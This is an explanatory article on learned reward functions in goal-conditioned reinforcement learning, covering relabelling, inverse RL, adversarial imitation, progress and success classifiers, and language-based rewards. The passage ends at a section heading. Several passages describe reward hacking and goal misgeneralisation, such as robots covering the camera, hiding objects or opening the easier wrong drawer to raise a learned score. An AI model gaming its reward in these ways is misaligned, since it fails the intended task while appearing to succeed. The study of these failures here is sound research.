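# Learned rewards in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, and how they go wrong

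## What is a goal-conditioned agent, and why learn its reward?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. Usually the agent has one task and one reward, but goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single agent on many tasks. At the start of each attempt the agent receives a goal, such as a target position for a box or the sentence "open the middle drawer", and the reward depends on whether it reaches that goal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to work by Kaelbling in 1993. Much of the research since then concerns robot arms and navigation, often in simulation. All of it needs some way to decide whether the agent has reached the goal, and for many useful goals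 nobody knows how to write a program that does this.

### The decision problem

A robot arm, the agent in this example, faces a cabinet with three drawers. A state, $s$, describes the world at one moment, including the angles of the arm's joints and how far each drawer is open. An action, $a$, is something the robot can do next, such as moving its gripper a few centimetres. A policy, $\pi$, is the rule that picks an action in each state. After every action, the agent receives a reward and the world moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. One attempt is an episode, and its recording is a rollout.

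The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. A value function $V(s)$ estimates the expected return from state $s$, and a Q-function $Q(s,a)$ estimates the expected return after taking action $a$ in that state. An agent with an accurate Q-function for the best policy only has to pick the action with the highest Q-value.

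A goal-conditioned problem adds a goal $g$ as an input to the reward, which becomes $r(s,a,g)$, and to the policy, which becomes $\pi(s,g)$. The goal stays fixed for the whole episode. Pulling the top handle earns a different reward under "open the top drawer" than under "open the middle drawer", although the drawers move the same way in both cases.

Earlier systems kept a separate value function for each goal. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced these with a single function $V(s,g;\theta)$, typically a neural network with weights $\theta$, that takes both state and goal as input. They reasoned that goals resemble one another just as states do. An arm that is well placed to open a drawer by 50 mm is also well placed to open it by 60 mm, so experience with the first goal should improve the estimate for the second, even if the agent has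 never practised it. In their simplest case, every goal is a state, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for entering it. They side-stepped what they called the "thorny issue of where goals come from".

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair of an encoding, which the policy takes as input, and a goal-achievement function, which measures progress towards the goal. The learning algorithm doesn't check that the two agree. If the encoding is the sentence "open the middle drawer" but the achievement function rewards any open drawer, training will still run without an error message.

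### Learning from a failed attempt

The simplest achievement function is a yes-or-no test, $f_g(s)$, equal to 1 when state $s$ meets goal $g$ and 0 otherwise. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) turns this test into a reward of −1 for each step that leaves the goal unmet and 0 for each step that meets it. In its box-pushing task, the goal is met when the box is within a fixed distance of its target. *ACDC* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, still uses the same distance threshold and reward values.

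Such a reward is sparse, meaning that the agent learns nothing from it until it first succeeds. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a row of bits in which each action flips one bit and the goal is a particular pattern. Forty bits allow more than a trillion patterns, so an agent exploring them will in practice only ever receive a reward of −1. Designers can instead shape the reward by hand so that it rises as the agent gets closer to the goal, but this takes skill and tuning. Andrychowicz and colleagues mention a brick-stacking robot whose designers had to balance a cost function of five terms.

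Their remedy, hindsight experience replay, treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. Suppose each goal for the cabinet is three numbers, the desired openings of the top, middle and bottom drawers in millimetres, and the test passes when every drawer is within 5 mm of its target. "Open the middle drawer" might then be $g = (0, 54, 0)$. The robot takes four actions, catches the wrong handle and pulls out the top drawer.

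| Step | Openings after the step | Reward under the original goal (0, 54, 0) | Reward under the substitute goal (54, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | (15, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | (35, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | (54, 0, 0) | −1 | 0 |

The algorithm first stores the four steps in a memory called the replay buffer, with the original goal and a reward of −1 for each step. It then finds a goal that the final state meets, which requires a mapping $m(s)$ from states to goals. In this example, the mapping reads the three openings from the state and returns $(54, 0, 0)$. The algorithm stores the same four steps again with this substitute goal and recomputes their rewards, so the second copy ends in success. The agent trains on samples from both copies.

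The substitution is valid because the goal affected which actions the robot chose, but not how the drawers responded. It requires an "off-policy" learning algorithm, one that can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. Because a single network covers all goals, what it learns about gripping and pulling the top drawer may help with the middle one.

The procedure depends on the goal test. The mapping has to return a goal that the state meets, $f_{m(s)}(s) = 1$, and every number in the last column of the table comes from running the test again. If the test confused the top drawer with the middle one, step 4 would earn 0 under the original goal, and the robot would receive credit for a drawer it never touched. A bad mapping can also create false successes. If it described the final state as $(0, 54, 0)$, the second copy would enter the buffer as a successful opening of the middle drawer.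 Because relabelling scores each step under several goals, it runs the test more often, which gives an error more chances to reach the training data.

Relabelling has a weakness even when the test is perfect, which Schroecker and Isbell (2020) call hindsight bias in *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an agent walks beside a cliff and sometimes falls. After relabelling, it learns about its true goal mainly from the walks that ended well, so it underestimates the danger of the edge. Correcting the reward would not fix this, because the fault is in how the agent learns from it.

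### Why the test is hard to write

In a simulator, the drawer test takes one line of code. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this same task, "open the middle drawer", and counts a success when the simulator records that drawer as at least 54 mm open at the end. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020), a proposal for a standard robot task, points out that the designer of a simulated experiment typically knows which states are acceptable, but that knowing this may be infeasible on real hardware.

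A physical robot usually has cameras, and a camera image is a grid of coloured pixels with no entry for "middle drawer, 54 mm". To write the test, someone must first build a system that finds the drawers in the image and measures them. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, list ways researchers had avoided this: thermal cameras to follow liquids, motion-capture sensors to follow objects, and an accelerometer to report the state of a door. Each new task needs new instruments, which are missing outside the laboratory. They also note that this effort defeats the purpose of learning directly from images, which was to avoid building a separate perception system. Rope and cloth are even harder because they have no single position to measure. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning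 and Planning*, include deformable objects among the cases where an objective is difficult to program.

A photograph of the finished task can encode the goal, but the robot still needs a way to judge whether its current view matches the photograph. The photograph may also leave the goal partly unspecified, since Batra and colleagues observe that an object hidden from the camera could be in any of several places.

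Even if a robot knew the position of every fork to the millimetre, it would still have no test for whether it had achieved the goal "tidy the table". Xu and Hsu (2023), in *Tidy Up the Table*, remark that people understand tidiness readily but find it hard to express as rules or as a reward function. Its criteria can also conflict, since a pencil belongs near the notebook if objects are grouped by use, but perhaps beside a fork if they are grouped by shape. Kee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Tidiness Score-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Visual Tabletop Rearrangement*, collected data in which a table can be tidy in more than one way, such as with the fork to the left of the plate and the knife to the right, or with both on the left. They trained a neural network to score pictures of tables from 0 for a mess to 1 for a well-arranged scene, and used the score in place of a goal test.

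Fitting a function to data in this way is the general solution, and the data come mostly in three forms. Demonstrations are recordings of somebody doing the task, often by steering the robot remotely or moving its arm by hand. They contain a lot of information, but they are laborious to collect, and inferring what a person wanted from what they did requires an assumption about how people choose their actions. Examples of success are easier to collect. They are pictures of the finished state, and a success classifier learns from them to output the probability that a new picture shows the goal achieved. Singh and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to say whether an outcome is a success than to write a program that does so. The robot still has to discover how to reach the goal, since the pictures show only the end result. The third source is language. The user only types the instruction,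 and a model trained on images together with text scores how well the robot's video fits it.

### The vocabulary of error, with one drawer

Suppose someone tells the robot to open the middle drawer. The intended reward would score every rollout exactly as that person wants, say 1 if the middle drawer ends up open and 0 if it does not. The simulator's 54 mm test closely approximates this reward but doesn't match it exactly. A rollout that opens both the middle and top drawers passes the test, though the person may well mind that the top one is open. Luo and colleagues separately count how often the other drawer opens, whether or not the task succeeds.

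The learned reward, or reward model, is a function, fitted to data, that does the scoring in its place. In one of their set-ups, it takes eight video frames and the instruction, and returns a probability of success.

Misspecification is any difference between the learned and intended rewards that can change which behaviour is best. Many differences have no such effect. For example, a learned reward that gives 0.9 to every success and 0.2 to every failure still ranks all policies as the intended reward does. Now suppose the goal is to open the middle drawer, and the learned reward gives 0.9 for opening it, 0.8 for opening the top one and 0.1 for opening nothing. Success still scores highest, but suppose the middle drawer is stiff, and a robot pulling on it succeeds half the time and otherwise opens nothing. That policy gets an average reward of 0.5. A policy that always opens the easy top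 drawer gets 0.8, so it scores higher under the learned reward, although the intended reward gives it 0 and the first policy 0.5. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses a broader definition that counts any change in the order of preference, even among behaviours that are all far from the best.

A robot that switches to the top drawer because the score is higher there is reward hacking, which means behaving in a way that raises the learned reward while failing or harming the intended task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) recalls an older case, in which a robot tricked the reward model by positioning itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. The paper also precisely defines when a pair of rewards is hackable. Hackability means that hacking could happen, but as *A Definition of Catastrophic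 Performance* (2026) points out, it does not determine whether the trained policy will do well or badly.

A false positive is a failed rollout scored as a success, and a false negative is a successful rollout scored as a failure. When the reward is a number, both depend on the threshold for "success". Luo and colleagues show a rollout that opens the upper drawer and scores as highly as one that opens the drawer named in the instruction, so any threshold that accepts the correct rollout also accepts the wrong one. They call this a wrong-object failure, meaning that the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name. A false negative might be a rollout in which the middle drawer opens fully but the arm hides it from the camera.

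The two mistakes have different effects once an agent trains on the score. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, which means towards false positives and away from false negatives. Singh and colleagues therefore blame the exploitation of success classifiers on false positives alone. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, also guards against states to which the classifier wrongly assigns a high probability of success. False negatives still do harm, because they withhold reward the robot has earned and can steer it away from a good way of doing the task.

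### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

A robot can also open the wrong drawer even if its reward was always correct. For example, it might train in a simulator with a correct test for success, but where the middle drawer happens to have a red handle in every scene. "Open the middle drawer" and "pull the red handle" then earn identical rewards, so nothing in training favours the first over the second. If the red handle is later moved to the bottom drawer, the robot may smoothly open that one instead.

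This is goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as competent pursuit of an undesired goal by a system that received correct feedback throughout its training. Under this definition, the system must still be able to do the intended task in the new situation. If the arm flailed at the air because someone had turned the camera upside down, that would be an ordinary failure of skill. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two faults can also occur together, when a designer specifies the goal imperfectly and the agent then generalises badly from it.

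A misspecified reward and a misgeneralised goal can lead to the same behaviour, such as a robot holding the wrong drawer open. One way to tell them apart is to score the rollout with the reward the robot trained on. A low score means the reward was right about this rollout and the policy was at fault, while a high score means the reward was at fault. A learned reward could give a high score even in the red-handle case, because a success classifier fitted to pictures of red-handled middle drawers may, like the policy, rely on the colour.

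## How is a reward learned from demonstrations or examples of success?

Inverse reinforcement learning takes recorded behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it, reversing the usual search for behaviour that earns a given reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) describes the aim as finding a cost, the negative of a reward, that is lower on average for the demonstrator's behaviour than for that of any other policy. An agent that already has a goal-conditioned policy can infer just a goal instead of a whole reward. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025), the agent first practises reaching goals that it sets itself. It then infers the demonstrator's goal from a single demonstration and passes that goal to its policy.

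### The maximum-entropy model

Someone steering a robot arm towards the middle drawer may overshoot the handle or catch the wrong one. If an algorithm assumed that people demonstrate perfectly, one such slip would rule out the correct reward. It needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the demonstrator's actions depend on the reward, that leaves room for mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues proposed a widely used one in 2008, the maximum-entropy model. In it, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$, the full sequence of states and actions in an episode, grows exponentially with its total reward. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, write it as

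$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_1)\prod_{t} p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\, e^{r(s_t,a_t)}$$

The environment, not the demonstrator, determines the probabilities of the starting state and of each transition. The reward enters only through the exponentials, which multiply to $e$ raised to the total reward. Suppose the starting-state and transition probabilities multiply to the same value for two trajectories. If both earn the same total reward, the demonstrator is equally likely to produce either, and if one earns 1 more, the demonstrator is about 2.7 times as likely to produce that one.

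Fitting the reward is easiest to follow when it is a weighted sum of features, $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta \cdot f(s,a)$. Write $f(\tau)$ for the features added up over a trajectory. The logarithm of the trajectory's probability is then $\theta \cdot f(\tau) - \log Z(\theta)$, plus terms that don't depend on $\theta$, where $Z$ is the total that makes all the probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm chooses $\theta$ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible, and differentiating gives the direction in which to move:

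$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}[f(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[f(\tau)]$$

The first term is the demonstrator's average features, computed from the recordings. The second comes from $\log Z$ and is the average features the model predicts for somebody acting on the current reward. Suppose one feature marks trajectories that open the middle drawer and another marks those that open the top drawer. In ten demonstrations, the person opens the middle drawer nine times and the top one once, so the first term is (0.9, 0.1). Before any fitting, the model assigns the two drawers equal probability, so the second term is (0.5, 0.5). The difference, (0.4, −0.4), raises the weight on the middle drawer and lowers the weight on the top one. The updates stop when the two averages match, which happens here when the weights differ by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Adding 5 to both weights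 would fit the recordings equally well because only the difference between the weights matters, which is a first sign that demonstrations do not determine a unique reward. For a neural network, the gradient of the network's output replaces the features.

The second term requires a lot of computation because the algorithm has to solve a reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward, to work out what somebody acting on that reward would do. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019), a survey, says this inner loop may require an extremely large amount of computation, and adds that letting a robot practise under a half-learned reward takes time and can be unsafe.

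The model is also wrong when the world is partly random. A hard jerk on the handle might usually jam the drawer but occasionally open it at once. Because the formula weights whole trajectories by their reward, it gives extra weight to the lucky ones, as if a person could count on being lucky. Fu and colleagues call the resulting behaviour risk-seeking. They correct this by holding the world's probabilities fixed and letting only the choice of actions vary.

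### Letting a discriminator supply the reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, avoids solving the whole inner problem each time. It trains two networks in alternation. The discriminator $D(s)$ outputs the probability that a state came from the demonstrator and not from the agent, and it learns by minimising the usual loss for a two-way classifier:

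$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}[\log D(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\log(1-D(s))]$$

The other network is the policy, which trains for a while on the reward $-\log(1-D(s))$. The agent then collects new rollouts, the discriminator trains on those, and the cycle repeats. The discriminator here takes only states as input, following *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019), whereas Ho and Ermon's original also takes actions.

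For a given policy, the best discriminator outputs the demonstrator's share of the visits to each state. A state that the demonstrator visits three times as often as the agent gets $D = 0.75$ and a reward of 1.39. A state that the demonstrator visits a third as often as the agent gets $D = 0.25$ and a reward of 0.29. The agent therefore moves towards states it visits less often than the demonstrator does, until it visits every state as often as the demonstrator. $D$ is then 0.5 everywhere, and every state earns 0.69. The policy may be excellent, but the final reward is the same for an open drawer as for a closed one. Xu and Denil note that the reward in GAIL serves only to produce the imitation.

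Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) changes the discriminator so that something reusable remains. Its discriminator has the fixed form

$$D_\theta(s,a) = \frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a) + \pi(a\mid s)}$$

and the policy trains on $\log D_\theta - \log(1-D_\theta)$. Substituting the first formula into the second leaves $\log p_\theta(s,a) - \log \pi(a\mid s)$. The second part is a bonus for actions the policy rarely takes, which keeps its behaviour varied. The first part is the learned reward, and because it doesn't contain the policy, a designer can keep it after training and try it on another agent.

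Both methods need the discriminator's task to be fairly hard. If the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent from the demonstrator, it may output 0.001 both for a robot resting on the table and for a robot with its gripper around the right handle. Under GAIL both then receive a reward of about 0.001, so the reward doesn't favor the second. This happens easily with camera images, since the demonstrations may have different lighting. The problem also gets worse as the agent improves. Early on, the agent's clumsiness distinguishes it from the demonstrator, but once it does the task well, only irrelevant details do.

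Xu and Denil observed the discriminator overfitting when a simulated robot arm learned to lift a banana-shaped object using a reward computed from images. With plain GAIL, the discriminator overfitted from the start and the policy did not learn. Heavy random distortion of the images, including changes of brightness, cropping and added noise, let the policy make progress. Even then, the discriminator continued to recognise the demonstrations it had trained on, while its scores for equally successful but unseen demonstrations fell as training continued. It had therefore partly memorised its training set.

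### Using time as the label

A discriminator trains on only two labels, but the order of frames in a successful recording can provide graded ones. If the recording has $T$ frames, frame $t$ can have the label $t/T$, so the middle frame gets 0.5 and the last gets 1. A network that learns to predict these labels from images is a progress reward, and it needs no hand labeling. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes temporal order as the most common source of fully automatic progress labels.

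Lee, Szot and colleagues, in *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*, use a variant that depends on the number of steps left. The label, which they call goal proximity, is $\delta^{T-t}$ with $\delta = 0.95$. The last frame gets 1, a frame ten steps earlier gets 0.60, and a frame fifty steps earlier gets 0.08. They also tried labels that rise linearly, like $t/T$, but found that the exponential form did better on most tasks. Their network $f$ minimises

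$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}\big[(f(s_t)-\delta^{T-t})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[f(s_t)^2\big]$$

The second term pulls the scores of the agent's own states towards 0, so that a state the demonstrator never visited cannot keep a high score by accident. The reward for a step is the gain in proximity, $f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t)$. Apart from discounting, these gains add up to the final proximity minus the initial one, so moving back and forth gives no net reward. Lee and colleagues also train five such networks and subtract a penalty where the networks' predictions differ.

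In a four-room maze, the agent reached nearly all its goals after learning from demonstrations that covered a quarter of the possible start and goal positions. GAIL reached about 30%, and a policy that copied the demonstrator's actions reached about 60%. When a robot arm had to pick up blocks from a wider range of positions than in the demonstrations, it succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for the best alternative. Most of the improvement came from the time labels, since the disagreement penalty added only a little on average. But the difference reward did poorly when the task was to rotate a block inside a robot hand. The same kind of proximity network beat GAIL on that task with a different reward formula, so the choice of formula matters even when the progress estimate is good.

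The second term of the loss pulls the predictions for the agent's states towards 0 even when the agent succeeds, so where the agent and demonstrator visit a state equally often, the best prediction is only half the correct label. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes a related problem that arises when the controls limit what the demonstrator can do. A robot may find a shorter path that the person could not take, but the states along it never appear in the demonstrations, so the network gives them low scores, which discourages the robot from taking that path.

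All of these labels rest on the assumption that later frames are closer to the goal. Suppose a person reaches the drawer handle by frame 30 of 100, fumbles with it until frame 60 and then pulls. The label $t/T$ rises from 0.3 to 0.6 during the fumbling, although the drawer has not moved, so a network that fits the labels well learns to reward fumbling. Zhang and colleagues list waiting, searching and careful alignment as periods when progress stalls, and note that real policies also retry actions and undo earlier work. They add that tests on smooth, successful recordings cannot show whether a model measures progress or just elapsed time.

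Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *VIP*, drew on time in a less direct way, which let them learn from a large collection of everyday videos of people. VIP stands for value-implicit pretraining. A network $\phi$ turns each image into a vector, and $d(o,g) = \lVert\phi(o)-\phi(g)\rVert$ is the distance between the vectors for an image $o$ and a goal image $g$. During training, the last frame of a video clip serves as the goal, $o_0$ is the first frame, and $o$ and $o'$ are neighbouring frames in between. The loss is

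$$\mathcal{L}_\phi = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(o_0,g)\big] + \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(1+\gamma\, d(o',g) - d(o,g)\big)\big]$$

(The signs follow the paper's derivation; the final formula as printed reverses two of them.) The first term reduces the distance between the clip's first frame and its last. The second counteracts the first by growing whenever a frame $o$ is less than one step farther from the goal $g$ than the next frame $o'$. Ideally the two balance at $d(o,g) = 1 + \gamma\, d(o',g)$, which is a discounted count of the steps remaining. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the frames one, two and three steps before the goal would lie at distances 1, 1.9 and 2.71. The robot then needs only a picture of the finished task, and its reward for each step is the reduction in distance to that picture. No frame is explicitly labeled, but if the person in the clip pauses, the pause still adds distance.

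Ma and colleagues tested the reward in a simulated kitchen with a program that searched for actions earning a high score. As they let it search harder, success with VIP rose to 44%. With rewards from other image networks, harder searching often lowered success, because the program found actions that scored high but had nothing to do with the task. They also trained a real arm from about 20 demonstrations per task, giving more weight to the moments that VIP scored as progress. In ten attempts at each task, it closed a drawer ten times, pushed a bottle nine times, placed a toy melon six times and folded a towel nine times. Without the weighting, and with the same image network, it succeeded five, five, one and two times. Ten attempts per task is a small sample, but the arm did better with the weighting on all four tasks. When VIP trained only on the 20 demonstrations, without the everyday videos,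 the arm failed every time.

### Success classifiers and the agent's own failures

Pictures of the finished task contain no time order and no examples of failure. A success classifier $C(s)$ needs both kinds of example, since it learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[\log C(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{negative}}[\log(1-C(s))]$$

The simplest way to get negative examples is to let the robot move at random, record what it sees, and train the classifier once. Most of those images will show the arm waving in front of closed drawers, and few will show the top drawer open or the gripper covering the lens. The loss therefore barely constrains $C$ in these rarer states, and some of them will score high by chance. Training a policy to maximise $C$ will push it towards those high-scoring states, and the classifier won't be corrected when the policy reaches one because its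 training data never change.

Variational inverse control with events (VICE), the method of Fu and colleagues, keeps changing the data. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Train the classifier to separate the success examples from these states.
3. Update the policy on the classifier's new scores.

VICE is in effect AIRL with images of the desired outcome in place of full demonstrations. Its classifier has the same fixed form as the AIRL discriminator and minimises the loss above, with the agent's latest states as the negatives. If the policy gets a high score by covering the camera lens, images from the covered lens become negatives in the next round, and their score falls.

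Fu and colleagues also separate two things a user might mean by a goal. The event might have to hold at every step, as in keeping a unicycle upright, or it might only have to happen once. For the second meaning, the value of an action is the logarithm of the probability that the event happens now or, failing that, later:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \log\Big(p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t) + p(e_t=0\mid s_t,a_t)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\big]\Big)$$

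Here $e_t = 1$ means that the event happens at step $t$, and $V$ is the logarithm of the probability that it happens from the next state onwards. In a simulated running task with hand-written event probabilities, an agent trained to reach a target once came within 0.97 of it on average, compared with 2.01 for an agent trained to be there at every step.

The paper then compared VICE with a classifier trained once on random negatives, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true yes-or-no signal. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs when the event had to happen once.

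| Task | Classifier trained once | VICE | True yes-or-no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving through a maze | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged "ant" crawling to a spot | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Arm pushing a cylinder | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The ant started 3 metres from its goal, so on average the agent trained on the fixed classifier ended up farther away than it began. The ant results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.56 for the fixed classifier and 0.55 for VICE. VICE beat the true signal on the last two tasks. The true signal is sparse, whereas the learned score rises before the agent reaches the goal.

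### When the agent's data include successes

Once the robot begins to succeed, VICE labels those successes as negatives too. Suppose they look just like the success examples, and a fraction $q$ of the agent's states are successes. If the two halves of the loss have equal weight, an ordinary classifier minimizes the loss by giving each success a score of $1/(1+q)$. This score falls as the robot improves, from 1 when it always fails to 0.67 when half its states are successes and 0.5 when all of them are.

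Xu and Denil therefore treat the agent's data as unlabelled, an unknown mixture of successes and failures. The technique, positive-unlabelled learning, starts from the loss one would use if someone had sorted the mixture. Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in it, and let $R(s)$ be the classifier's score, which also serves as the learned reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[-\log R(s)] + (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{failure}}[-\log(1-R(s))]$$

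No one has a set of labelled failures, so the second term is out of reach. But an average over the agent's data is a weighted average over its successes and failures:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\cdot] = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[\cdot] + (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{failure}}[\cdot]$$

Rearranging this gives the failure term from quantities that are available, and putting it into the loss yields

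$$\mathcal{L}_R = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[-\log R(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[-\log(1-R(s))] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[-\log(1-R(s))]$$

The last term subtracts the loss that comes from scoring the agent's successes highly. Suppose a sound classifier gives 0.9 to every open middle drawer and 0.1 to every closed one, and half of the agent's images show the drawer open. If all the agent's images count as failures, the loss is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.303$ for an open drawer and $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$ for a closed one, for an average of 1.204. Nearly all of that comes from open drawers, which the classifier scored correctly. The last term subtracts half of 2.303, or 1.151, which leaves 0.053. Sorting the images by hand and counting the loss only on the real failures would give the same figure, half of 0.105.

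The term subtracted to correct for the agent's successes assumes that the classifier scores them the same way as the success examples. A classifier that has memorised the examples breaks this assumption. If it gives 0.99 to the examples and 0.01 to everything the agent does, the agent's images add an average loss of only 0.010, but the subtracted term is half of 4.605, so the estimated loss on failures is −2.29. The true loss can't be negative, yet training would push the estimate still lower. Xu and Denil therefore use a version by Kiryo and colleagues that sets a lower limit on the estimate, at or slightly below zero. When the estimate falls below this limit, the training step reverses direction and undoes some of the memorising.

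They tested this on a simulated walker and on the arm, with 50 demonstrations for walking and for lifting and 200 for stacking one cube on another. All versions learned to walk. On lifting, the corrected version of GAIL performed nearly as well as the demonstrator, and it learned faster and ended with better performance than ordinary GAIL with distorted images. On stacking, it fell short of the best possible performance but still did much better than GAIL. Its discriminator also kept recognising demonstrations that were not used to train it, while GAIL's did not.

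Xu and Denil used the same loss with a reward model fitted to states that already had reward labels. The loss trains a classifier to recognise states that resemble the labelled ones, and the agent receives no reward in the rest. Without the classifier, the reward model kept rewarding a walker that struck a walking pose and stood still, a lifting arm that dropped the object once its gripper was out of the camera's view, and a stacking arm that hid all the objects from the camera. With it, the lifting policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

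The weak point is that $\eta$ is unknown and changes as the robot improves. Xu and Denil kept it fixed throughout training and found that 0.5 worked best for lifting. The classifier labeled everything a failure when $\eta$ was much lower and everything a success when it was much higher.

In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to an agent that learns only from a fixed set of recorded episodes. For each of four tasks with a simulated arm, they had 8,000 episodes, about a quarter of them successful. They treated a small random share of the successes as demonstrations and left all other episodes unlabelled. They too set $\eta$ to 0.5, well above the actual share of successes. The table shows the average true return on two of the tasks, with the standard deviation over three runs.

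| Reward used for training | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 312 ± 9 | 300 ± 3 |
| Learned, with the positive-unlabelled loss | 214 ± 13 | 257 ± 7 |
| Learned, treating unlabelled data as failures | 173 ± 13 | 232 ± 8 |
| 1 for every demonstration state, 0 for all others | 58 ± 10 | 208 ± 5 |

The last row shows what a classifier would produce if it had completely memorised the demonstrations. The corrected loss improves on the ordinary one in both columns, but closes only about a third of the remaining gap to the true reward. Żołna and colleagues also tried penalising the classifier if it could tell demonstrations from other episodes by their first ten frames, before the arm has done anything meaningful. That scored 224 on the first task but only 178 on the second, less than using no remedy.

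### Predicting future success without a separate reward

The methods so far learn a reward and then train a policy on it. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, skip the first stage. Their method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), trains a classifier $C(s,a)$ to judge whether an action will lead to success at some later time. The ratio $C/(1-C)$ estimates the probability of future success, with later successes counting for less, so it plays the role of a Q-function. The policy simply picks actions for which $C$ is high. The loss is

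$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[-\log C(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[-\gamma w \log C(s,a) - \log(1-C(s,a))\big]$$

$$w = \frac{C(s',a')}{1-C(s',a')}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy would take there. The first term raises $C$ on the success examples, for which the current policy supplies the actions, and the last term lowers it on the agent's own transitions. The middle term carries success backwards in time. Suppose the gripper has just closed on the right handle and the classifier puts the chance of success from the next state at $w = 0.8$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss for the present step is lowest when $C/(1-C) = 0.72$, which means $C \approx 0.42$. The step before that then aims for 0.65, and so on back to the start of the episode. A step on the way to success can therefore score well even though it counts as a negative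 in the last term.

Eysenbach and colleagues gave the method 200 success examples for each of seven simulated manipulation tasks, including opening a drawer. It outperformed VICE and both positive-unlabelled methods on all seven. On two of the tasks, picking an object from a bin and hammering a nail, none of the alternatives made any progress. However, the classifier's probabilities were poorly calibrated, so a predicted ratio of 0.72 does not mean that 72% of such attempts succeed. The method also struggled to learn harder tasks from camera images. It failed when the examples were full demonstrations, which is unsurprising because it treats every example state as a finished task.

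Skipping the reward does not remove the need to assume something about where the examples came from. Eysenbach and colleagues show that pictures of success cannot by themselves reveal how likely each state is to count as a success. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{success}\mid s) = \frac{p_U(s\mid \text{success})\; p_U(\text{success})}{p_U(s)}$$

where $p_U(s)$ is how often the person collecting the examples was in state $s$, whether or not the task was done. Nobody records that. RCE fills the gap by assuming that the person visited states as often as they occur in the robot's own data, and the paper points out that earlier methods, VICE among them, assume the same without stating it. The assumption fails when person and robot have different abilities. If someone tidying a room mostly uses the shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor, the high shelf appears often among the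 successes and rarely in the robot's data. The formula then rates the high shelf as the more satisfactory place to put things, and the robot will strain to reach it when the low one would have done.

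## How is a sentence turned into a reward?

A success classifier trained on pictures of an open middle drawer works only for that goal, and each new goal needs new pictures. A reward that takes the instruction as an input could, in principle, work for any goal a person can put into words. Researchers have built such rewards in three ways. Some train a network on instructions paired with outcomes, assuming that each recorded outcome satisfies its instruction and that the pairs cover the words people will use. Others use a model already trained on captioned pictures to measure how well the camera image fits the sentence, assuming that the fit improves as the task gets done. Still others have a language model write the reward as a program, assuming that the program has access to everything that matters, such as how far each drawer is open.

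### Training on instructions and their outcomes

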